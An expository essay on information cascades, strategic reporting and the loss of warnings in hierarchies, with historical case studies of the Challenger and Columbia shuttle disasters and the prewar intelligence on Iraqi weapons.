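Putting the most accurate reviewer first can make the final decision worse. Suppose the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. The second reviewer defers to her even when his own result disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The final decision is therefore wrong 29% of the time, nearly double the rate for equally accurate reviewers. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself. A chair can impose it by asking junior members to speak before senior ones.

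A cascade is also easy to break, because it can rest on as few as two test results. Suppose a thousand reviewers have signed off the component on that basis, and someone publishes one more test, no more reliable than any reviewer's own, that indicates a fault. The new test offsets one of the two results. The next reviewer whose own test indicates a fault faces even odds that the component is faulty, so her evidence counts again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for signals that are right 75% of the time. Without published evidence, a line of 1,000 people ended in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one published signal per 1,000 people raised this to 0.86, and an average of ten to 0.98.

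Conformity from other causes is harder to break than a cascade. If reviewers agree because the organisation punishes dissenters, each additional signature makes dissent harder, and one more test result may not change any verdicts. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a manager may also imitate a predecessor to protect his own reputation. These cases can look just like a cascade from outside.

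For this reason, it is hard to prove that a cascade has occurred in the field. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. That fits the model closely because the patients could see the refusals but knew less about the reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues' original paper used the example of tonsil removal, which in 1938 was half as common as the national average in some English regions and three times as common in others. Differences in medical opinion seemed to be the only explanation. But doctors can share an opinion because they trained together, even if none of them ignored their own observations.

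### Urns in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows everyone's private signal. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark ball, the other two dark and one light. A die roll determined which urn was used. Participants took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each ball drawn therefore indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. Participants could hear the earlier announcements but not see the earlier draws, and they earned money for a correct answer.

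Participants formed cascades in about 70% of the rounds in which the early announcements made it rational. Some of these cascades reached the wrong answer because the first draws happened to be misleading.

The result shows that cascades occur among people who gain nothing from agreeing with each other. It is weaker evidence that they reason as the model assumes. With these urns, Bayes' rule gives the same answer as counting the announcements together with one's own ball and going with the majority. Someone who only counts would join the cascade at the right moment, but would keep treating later announcements as fresh evidence, and so would think the case stronger after ten agreeing verdicts than after two.

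Later experiments suggest that people often follow their own signals when they should follow others. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 experiments. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, though anything above even odds would have justified doing so. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing. In some laboratory networks, however, people gave too much weight to what they inferred from others' choices, and more so as the number of choices grew.

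Participants who stubbornly follow their private signals lose money, but they help later participants because their verdicts add evidence to the record. Cascades among real people are therefore probably less complete and less permanent than the model predicts. A reviewer seldom knows, though, that her evidence is exactly as good as her predecessors'. If she believes they had more time or better access, she has more reason to defer than anyone in the urn experiments.

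### When a bare recommendation works better than the details

Sharing all the evidence can prevent a cascade, but a partial account can start one. Arya, Glover and Mittendorf (2006), in *Hierarchical reporting, aggregation, and information cascades*, argue that a lower tier may do better to send up only an overall recommendation. Managers at the next level are then less certain how strong the case is, so they are more willing to use and report their own views. If they had seen the details, they might have rubber-stamped the proposal.

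A small extension of the component example shows how this can work. Two testers report to six department heads. Each head also has her own test result and cannot see the other heads' verdicts. A director with no test result sees the six verdicts and whatever the testers sent up, and goes with the weight of the evidence. Each test result is right 70% of the time.

If the heads see both testers' results and these agree, all six follow them regardless of their own tests, and the director learns nothing from the six identical verdicts. Now suppose the testers send up only "accept" or "reject", and toss a coin when they disagree. This recommendation is right 70% of the time, the same as one head's own test. A head whose test contradicts it has even odds of being right either way, and goes with her own result. All six verdicts now carry information, and the director's risk of error falls from 15.8%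 to 12.6%.

The advantage disappears if three testers report only their majority view. That view is right 78% of the time, which is enough to outweigh any one head's test, so all six heads copy it. If the heads had seen the three separate results, they would still have had a reason to rely on their own tests when the testers split two to one.

| | Heads see the testers' results | Heads see only a recommendation | Director sees everyone's results |
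|---|---|---|---|
| Two testers | 15.8% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Three testers | 10.6% | 21.6% | 9.9% |

A bare recommendation therefore helps only when the next tier has its own evidence, the recommendation is weak enough for that evidence to outweigh it, and someone above can combine the evidence. In a single line of two testers, one manager and a director with her own test, the director errs 21.6% of the time under either policy, because she gains information from the manager's evidence but loses as much from the testers'.

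The case for sending up less detail is therefore quite narrow. Recommendations in real organisations often come from the people who know most, and a manager who believes this will follow them however little detail they contain. In both rows, giving the director every result works at least as well as hiding the details. Hiding them compensates for managers who report only verdicts, and asking those managers for their evidence would be simpler.

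### Reporters who want a particular decision

In the cases so far, everyone wanted the right answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) studies an informed reporter who wants something slightly different from what the decision-maker wants. The reporter can make claims without effort or penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check them.

Suppose a component needs between 0 and 10 more weeks of testing, with every length equally likely. The engineer knows the right length. The director wants to grant exactly that, but the engineer always wants one week more. If the director believed precise figures, an engineer who needed four weeks would ask for five. Once the director learned to subtract a week, the engineer would ask for six. No precise figure can be credible, even though they disagree by only a week.

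A vague report can be credible. Suppose the engineer says only "a little" or "a lot", and the director takes these to mean less or more than three weeks. Her best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 1.5 weeks and 6.5 weeks. An engineer who needs exactly three weeks would like four, which is equally far from both. One who needs less than three prefers to get 1.5 weeks by saying "a little", and one who needs more prefers to get 6.5 by saying "a lot". Neither gains by lying, so the director can believe the report.

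The number of usable categories shrinks as the interests diverge. Three categories are possible with a bias of half a week. Once the bias reaches 2.5 weeks, the director can learn nothing from the engineer's words and might as well grant five weeks every time.

Both the engineer and the director suffer when the director grants 6.5 weeks to a component that needs ten. The engineer would therefore also do better on average if he could commit himself to telling the truth.

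A compulsory box for the exact number of weeks would not help here, because people would fill it with figures nobody could believe. Managers may get more information from employees who have a stake in the decision by changing who reports to whom. Migrow models a manager who, knowing that employees will slant their reports to influence the decision, commits in advance to a hierarchy that fixes who communicates with whom and in what order.

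### Ideas that middle managers hold back

A middle manager can also say nothing about a proposal. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that extra layers of management should make her more forthcoming, because she can send doubtful proposals upward knowing that her superiors will recheck them and probably catch the bad ones. Organisational psychologists expect her to be less forthcoming, because people in tall hierarchies fear criticism for sending up something bad, or feel that they have no influence over what happens to it and stop trying.

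*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested these predictions at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006, the company invited staff to submit ideas through a website, usually in about 50 words. A middle manager judged whether each idea was useful locally, useful across the business, both or neither. Ideas with possible wider use went to the manager's superiors. Ideas judged useful in neither way dropped out, and nobody checked them again.

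In 9,765 of these assessments, managers in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas up. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number of ideas passed up by roughly 10%. They found no such effect when managers judged an idea's local usefulness, where they and their peers kept control of the decision. This makes it less likely that worse ideas or harsher managers explain the difference.

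The weak point is the measure of hierarchy. Reitzig and Maciejovsky calculated it for whole business units and sampled only three, so the study compares just three hierarchies, however many ideas the managers assessed. The units may also have differed in other ways. Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for unit size and rejected several other explanations, including differences in how units rewarded managers, but with only three units, others remain possible. They also judged the quality of ideas mainly by counting words, so the study cannot show how many of the missing ideas were good.

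They followed it with an experiment to separate the two psychological explanations. Sixty students played employees who screened ten ideas per round and had one or two simulated superiors. The students could pay to learn an idea's exact quality, and had enough money to check six of the ten. Everyone's earnings depended partly on the organisation avoiding mistakes. Some students paid a fine of 400 units for every bad idea they forwarded, which represented fear of criticism. Others paid 200 units in administrative costs for every idea they forwarded, good or bad, which represented lack of control.

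Adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas students sent up by about two per round when there was a charge on every idea, but changed it by only about a tenth of an idea when there was a fine for bad ideas. Without a charge or a fine, students sent up slightly more ideas with two superiors, as Sah and Stiglitz would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more than fear of negative feedback. But students in the experiment could avoid most fines by paying to inspect ideas first, while they could avoid the administrative charge only by forwarding fewer ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also set the amounts so that students earned more by forwarding fewer ideas to two superiors than to one. The experiment therefore shows that people respond when forwarding something takes time or money, but it provides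 little evidence about feelings of powerlessness. A larger fine, or the prospect of losing one's job, might have produced a different ranking of the two factors.

The students earned less because the simulated direct superior faced the same charge and therefore tended not to forward ideas to the top. With two superiors above her, an employee who sent a good idea up was likely to pay the charge and see the idea stop one level higher. Multiplying the losses at each stage of a longer reporting chain would miss this effect, because people hold information back when they expect the next stage to hold it back too.

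The 10% estimate for ideas, such as one for a new shampoo, does not apply to an engineer's warning. A warning is harder to pass up the hierarchy because it is bad news and may delay something the organisation wants, but easier because the engineer may have a professional duty to raise it. A middle manager who withholds a warning also has to answer for it if the component later fails, a risk that managers who rejected ideas on the website did not run.

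## Engineering warnings before the Challenger and Columbia disasters

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard, after engineers had raised concerns about the damage that destroyed them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Investigators later collected the memos, charts and testimony from each level of management, which makes it possible to compare what the engineers knew with what their superiors heard.

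The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the loss of Challenger to a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings in each joint between cases were supposed to hold back the hot gas, with the secondary ring as a backup to the primary.

Before every flight, reports on the boosters passed through four levels:

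- At Level IV, the contractor certified in writing that its parts were ready. For the boosters this was Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah.
- At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed the parts they supervised. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.
- At Level II, Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston.
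- At Level I, Jesse Moore of NASA headquarters chaired the final Flight Readiness Review, about two weeks before launch.

### The backup seal

In 1977, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure inside a firing motor. The designers had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but it opened. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. In the first he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and in the second he reported that the secondary O-ring could completely lose contact with the metal. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

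In 1980, NASA classified the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. According to the text of the same entry, nobody knew whether that backup, a secondary O-ring, would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. Aldrich told investigators after the Challenger accident that, based on the text, he would have classified the joint as a 1, the category without a backup.

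For two years, the booster joint's criticality rating had been more reassuring than the text beneath it. NASA removed the R, for "redundant," from the rating in December 1982, and headquarters signed a waiver so that the shuttle could keep flying. But managers continued to believe the old rating. Glynn Lunney, who handled the waiver at Level II, still assumed that the second seal would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly. Neither the new entry nor the waiver stated this assumption.

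### From eighteen pages to one

The designers of the shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. When gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, nobody mentioned the erosion at any level of the next flight readiness review.

O-ring erosion reached Level I, the top level of review, in March 1984, after flight 41-B returned with damaged rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. It also cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed, a margin of about 5%. Mulloy presented this argument to Level I using much the same charts that the lower levels had seen, and Level I approved the next flight.

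Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest shuttle launch up to then. Gas blew past primary rings in four joints and, for the first time, heat affected a secondary ring. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to its report, records the information presented at each review for the next mission.

| Date in 1985 | Review | Treatment of the damage |
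|---|---|---|
| 31 January | First review of the motor at Marshall | Early description of the damage, with earlier cases and predicted erosion |
| 8 February | Mulloy's booster review | Thiokol's most detailed analysis so far, which named cold as a factor |
| 12 February | Marshall's shuttle projects office | 18 pages, still naming cold as a factor |
| 14 February | Director of Marshall | No detailed treatment |
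| 21 February | Level I | A one-page chart that did not mention temperature |

The 18-page version concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was acceptable. The one-page version kept only the last conclusion. It called the damage an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially ruled out redundancy two years earlier. For support, it cited the March 1984 review, whose analysis was written ten months before the cold flight.

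Charts may leave out things said in a meeting, and the Rogers Commission received a videotape of Mulloy's Level I talk only after it had published its report. But according to the Commission, neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of Thiokol's concern about the cold.

### What headquarters knew by the end of 1985

In April 1985, a primary ring in one of flight 51-B's nozzle joints, at the bottom of the booster, never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and eroded the secondary ring as well. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, six in a row by the time of Challenger. NASA's rules required him to take such constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one. Mulloy's charts for Level I presented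 the problem as closed and omitted that the latest calculation had put the greatest possible erosion at only 0.070 inches.

Thiokol had meanwhile tested how fast a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F, it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a firing motor, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds. Thiokol reported the test results to Marshall in August.

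Headquarters received a full history of the erosion that month. Thiokol and Marshall listed every known case and called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical", but advised that it was safe to continue flying. The Commission judged this history detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. However, the briefing bypassed Aldrich, and its conclusions included no warning about cold weather.

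After that, the reports to Level I became even shorter. In September, Mulloy described new erosion in his charts as "within experience base". His December charts listed "No 61-B flight anomalies", although that flight had eroded rings in both nozzle joints. At Challenger's review on 15 January 1986, Mulloy reported no anomalies on a flight launched three days earlier, which turned out to have damage in three joints. It is unclear whether anyone had inspected its boosters before the review. Aldrich later gave a partial explanation, which was that Marshall no longer classified erosion as an anomaly and so did not file the anomaly reports that would have gone through his office.

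### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers raised the alarm, and Marshall arranged a conference call for 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to take the matter to Level II.

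On a second call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of his engineers, had seen the black soot from flight 51-C himself. He explained that cold rubber would fill the gap more slowly, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. When Marshall asked him to quantify the danger, he could not. Someone also pointed out that gas had blown past the rings on flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F.

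Mulloy disputed the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided to recommend a launch. When Thiokol announced this on the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

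Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich shortly afterwards to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At about 5 a.m. they spoke to William Lucas, Marshall's director, who was not in the launch decision chain. Lucas testified to the Rogers Commission that he learned of a concern among "some members of Thiokol" and that the two organisations had settled it unanimously. But almost all the Thiokol engineers involved had opposed the launch. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not hear about the dispute.

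### Flights without damage

The argument about temperature had depended largely on two flights, one cold and one warm. The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. When it plotted those flights by temperature, they were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Adding the flights without damage clearly showed that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

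| Ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table omits one warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature dividing cold flights from warm ones was chosen after the damage was known.

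The plots also count only damage to the joints between the cases, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather. If they are included, 10 of the 19 warm flights had some joint damage, and the same probability rises to about 1 in 9. A manager who thought of O-ring damage as a single problem therefore had some reason to doubt that cold was the cause.

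A change in leak testing could also explain the pattern, since all four cold flights took place after NASA raised the test pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. But among the 15 flights after the change, the joints between the cases were damaged on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones. Four flights are still too few to support the Commission's claim that damage was almost certain below 65°F. The engineers did not need that claim, because the forecast was more than 20 degrees below anything they had experience of.

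### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

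The estimates for the main engines alone were less neatly divided between engineers and managers.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Marshall's engineers reported to the NASA managers in the last row, so the estimated risk fell more than 300-fold from one level to the next. But the manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of Marshall's engineers, so not all engineers estimated a high risk.

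Managers pointed to the shuttle's record of success, which was weak evidence of safety. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was still 79%. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the rings had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded one by only a third of the depth needed to make it fail. He compared the ring to a bridge beam that has cracked a third of the way through under a normal load. Engineers build in a safety factor so that the beam does not crack at all. The rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the design had failed.

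### Foam on Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that the foam had broken a hole in the wing's front edge. Hot gas entered the wing through this hole when the shuttle returned sixteen days later.

NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team while Columbia was in orbit. The launch films did not show the damage clearly, so the engineers estimated it with Crater, a formula based on tests in which small projectiles hit heat-resistant tiles. The foam pieces in the tests measured about 3 cubic inches, and the team estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured up to 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result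 because the formula had overestimated damage in the tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, so they had to adapt data on ice impacts to assess it.

On 24 January, the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support for the flight. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the formula tended to overestimate damage. Lower down, the team acknowledged that foam could cause significant damage once it broke through a tile's coating. The two lowest bullets described the flight as "significantly outside of test database" and gave the volumes of the foam and the test pieces. Those bullets undermine the title, because tests on small pieces could not show that the formula overestimated the damage from a piece 640 times as large.

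McCormack then gave a spoken summary to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight and was chaired by Linda Ham. According to the transcript in the Board's report, he said that the analysis was incomplete and that the foam's size and point of impact were very uncertain. He expected tile damage but no burn-through. Ham summed this up as no danger to the flight and perhaps some repairs afterwards. At least some of the caveats therefore reached the meeting, but Ham left them out when she restated the conclusion.

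The Board also traced three requests for military images of Columbia in orbit. Ham stopped the effort on 22 January after asking other managers who needed the images and finding no one who did. Nobody asked the Debris Assessment Team, which wanted them badly. Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, had sent his request through the engineering department instead of through the managers running the flight. The team took the cancellation as a refusal. To reopen the matter, it had to show a mandatory need for the images, but it would have needed the images to show that. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision close to irresponsible but did not send it.

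After the accident, the Board had a piece of foam fired at a section of wing edge taken from a shuttle. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Slides, authority and acceptance

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, blamed the slides, arguing that nested bullets break up an argument and push the important qualifications to the bottom. The Crater slide fits this description well. The Board included Tufte's analysis in its report and criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers. Tufte had made a related criticism of Thiokol's charts in *Visual Explanations* (1997), noting that none of them showed damage against temperature for every flight.

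The timing suggests that the slide was not the main cause of Columbia's loss, because Ham had stopped the search for images two days before the briefing. Her team also listened to McCormack instead of studying the slide, and the engineers had concluded that Columbia could return safely. A technical paper would have made their doubts easier to see, but would probably have reached the same conclusion. In the Challenger case, the 18 pages of February 1985 were also briefing charts, and they included the warning about cold, which was lost when Marshall shortened them.

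Authority and schedule explain more of what happened on the eve of Challenger's launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology found in 1986 that NASA's drive towards 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout the agency. Mulloy acknowledged saying, in effect, that a 53°F limit might delay the shuttle until April. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer, which would make the reversal a case of strategic reporting. Mason, however, denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove it was safe to fly, but that night had to try to prove it was not. Rocha's team faced the same reversed burden of proof in 2003, when NASA was working towards a fixed date for a section of the space station.

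Thiokol's own engineers had already called the damage acceptable, which pressure on the night does not explain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had come to accept the evidence as normal rather than hidden it. Each flight that returned with damaged rings gave them a reason to expect more damage. This process, which she calls the normalisation of deviance, did not require anyone to break a rule. Mulloy told the Commission that he did not report the dispute to Aldrich because the forecast broke no launch rule and Level III had resolved the matter.

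The history of the erosion supports her. Level I saw the argument for accepting it in 1984, and headquarters received the full list of cases in August 1985 and let the flights continue. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. The foam strikes before the Columbia disaster followed a similar pattern. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow foam to strike it, but the Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

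Vaughan's account is less convincing about the cold. Thiokol's engineers had never accepted launching at such low temperatures as normal, and Lovingood, who worked under the same rules as Reinartz, thought Aldrich should be told of their objection. After seven people had died, Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Nobody had told him about it before the launch, so he could not accept or reject the risk.

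## Intelligence on Iraq's weapons, from source reports to public claims

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the intelligence claims passed up to leaders were mostly wrong, and several were stated with more certainty as they moved up, whereas the Challenger engineers' correct warning about the cold had stopped partway up the management chain. American and British leaders told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and wanted a nuclear one. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

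Two American inquiries compared the judgements with the intelligence behind them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush and chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its findings in 2005, including a *Case Study* on Iraq. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler reported in July 2004.

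In the United States, a claim usually began as a collector's report of what a source had said. Analysts at individual agencies then wrote assessments. On 1 October 2002, the agencies issued a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint view, which opened with a summary called the key judgments. Three days later, they released an unclassified white paper for Congress and the public. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the case to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003.

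### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Most of the detail about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He claimed that he had worked as an engineer on seven mobile plants and that one had begun production in 1997. A foreign intelligence service questioned him from 2000 onwards. He spoke in English and Arabic, which interpreters translated into another European language, and American defence officials then translated the reports back into English. The only American official who met him before the war noticed that he had a terrible hangover.

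In December 2000, analysts attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents to "a single source" and called it unconfirmed. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq "has transportable facilities" for producing them, "according to multiple sources". The extra sources added little. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that, without Curveball, the original source, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such a programme and was trying to buy suitable parts.

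Analysts had also used satellite images to find the sites Curveball described, and counted this as corroboration. The images showed buildings but no mobile plants. An engineer who had worked in Iraq could have known the buildings regardless of what was inside them.

Another source was an Iraqi major who spoke of mobile research laboratories. His American debriefer suspected that someone had coached him, but the report that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated called him "considered reliable". In May 2002, the agency issued a notice that some of his information was "pure fabrication". The estimate and Powell's speech still used him as a source. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech, but didn't realise that it used the major's information because the draft didn't identify him. If it had, the official could have caught the mistake. The WMD Commission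 found that the agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall reports from a discredited source.

The official who had met Curveball also read the draft. The day before the speech, he emailed a CIA manager to object to all four sources on the laboratories. The manager offered to discuss it, but added that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The manager later told the Senate committee that he had been trying to calm a friend, and that the CIA's analysts had already heard these objections many times. Powell had asked for solid intelligence but heard none of the objections, and he presented Curveball to the Security Council as an eyewitness.

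### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. On 10 April, CIA analysts wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". Such tubes can serve as the spinning rotors of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The next day, the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, judged another use more likely. By August, its analysts had shown that Iraq already made rockets from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and length.

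The CIA's case rested partly on the mistaken claim that the tubes matched a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The tubes' walls were more than three times as thick as those in any of his designs. That August, DIA analysts copied a figure of 2.8 millimetres for Zippe's walls from a CIA presentation they had found "very compelling". The true figure was below 1 millimetre. As with the wrong name in Zeng's chains, readers could not have spotted the error from the later document alone, but the analysts could have looked up the original.

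Over the following year, the CIA produced at least nine more reports on the tubes without offering further support for its conclusion. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not respond to them. George Tenet both ran the CIA and advised the president on behalf of all the agencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he did not know every agency's view until September 2002. Until then, he could have passed on only the CIA's view.

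According to the estimate, "most agencies" saw the tubes as part of "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium again. Of the four agencies that analysed evidence of every kind, the CIA and the DIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and the Energy and State Departments thought they probably were not. The majority depended on counting two other agencies, which specialise in collecting intercepted signals and satellite images. The count of verdicts therefore overstated how much independent judgement lay behind them, as in a cascade.

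The key judgments named the Department of Energy as a dissenter. The white paper attributed the two views only to "most intelligence specialists" and "some", so the public could not tell that the doubters included the centrifuge specialists. Officials told the committee that publishing an agency's dissent might give Iraq a believable cover story. But Iraq had declared the rockets to inspectors in 1996, so publishing the dissent would have revealed little except that some Americans found the explanation credible. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that the rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

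### Forty-five minutes

The British government's own dossier, published on 24 September 2002, claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's committee found that the intelligence behind this claim had passed from an Iraqi officer to an intermediary, then to an established source, before reaching MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes what is probably the same intelligence, in a September 2002 report from a foreign service it doesn't name. According to that report, Iraq needed an average of 20 minutes to move the munitions into place, and at most 45.

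On 9 September, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes agreed assessments for British ministers, reported that munitions could be ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. It left out what kind of munitions. Specialists assumed the source meant short-range battlefield weapons, which could not have threatened anyone outside the region.

The body of a draft dossier stated that Iraq "may be able" to deploy the weapons in that time, while the summary left out the "may". Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's director of communications, pointed out that the body was weaker than the summary. John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that he had tightened the language, and the "may" disappeared from the body. A reader who compared the published summary with the body would therefore have found no discrepancy. Some newspapers took the claim to mean that Iraq could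 hit British bases in Cyprus.

Brian Jones, who led the Defence Ministry's specialists on such weapons, objected in writing that the dossier's wording was too certain. His superiors replied that another report, too secret for his staff to see, supported the firmer language on chemical weapons. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003. Butler's committee concluded that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to. By then, MI6 also doubted one of the links in the reporting chain behind the claim.

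### How the estimate became a white paper

American intelligence estimates normally took months to write, but this one took less than three weeks. Analysts had one all-day meeting to argue over the draft, and no outside experts reviewed it. A senior official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have formed "an amen chorus".

The bluntest sentence in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", appeared in the key judgments but not in the body. Analysts from several agencies later said it should have begun with "we judge" or "we assess". The key judgments also gave an even chance that Iraq had a smallpox weapon. The body added that "credible evidence is limited", but this caveat was left out of the key judgments to save space. Americans were then debating whether to vaccinate the public against smallpox. An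 even chance is a better reason to vaccinate people if it is inferred from good evidence than if it mostly reflects ignorance, and readers of the key judgments could not tell which was the case.

More of the qualifications went in the white paper.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
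| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Department of Energy named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
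| Delivery of anthrax and other agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official in charge of the white paper had asked its drafter to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. He told the committee that the change was purely stylistic, and that the heading "key judgments" made clear to readers that the statements were judgments. But the agencies could have avoided the pronoun without removing the uncertainty, as they had in a 1998 white paper on the same subject, which used "we" only once and kept phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

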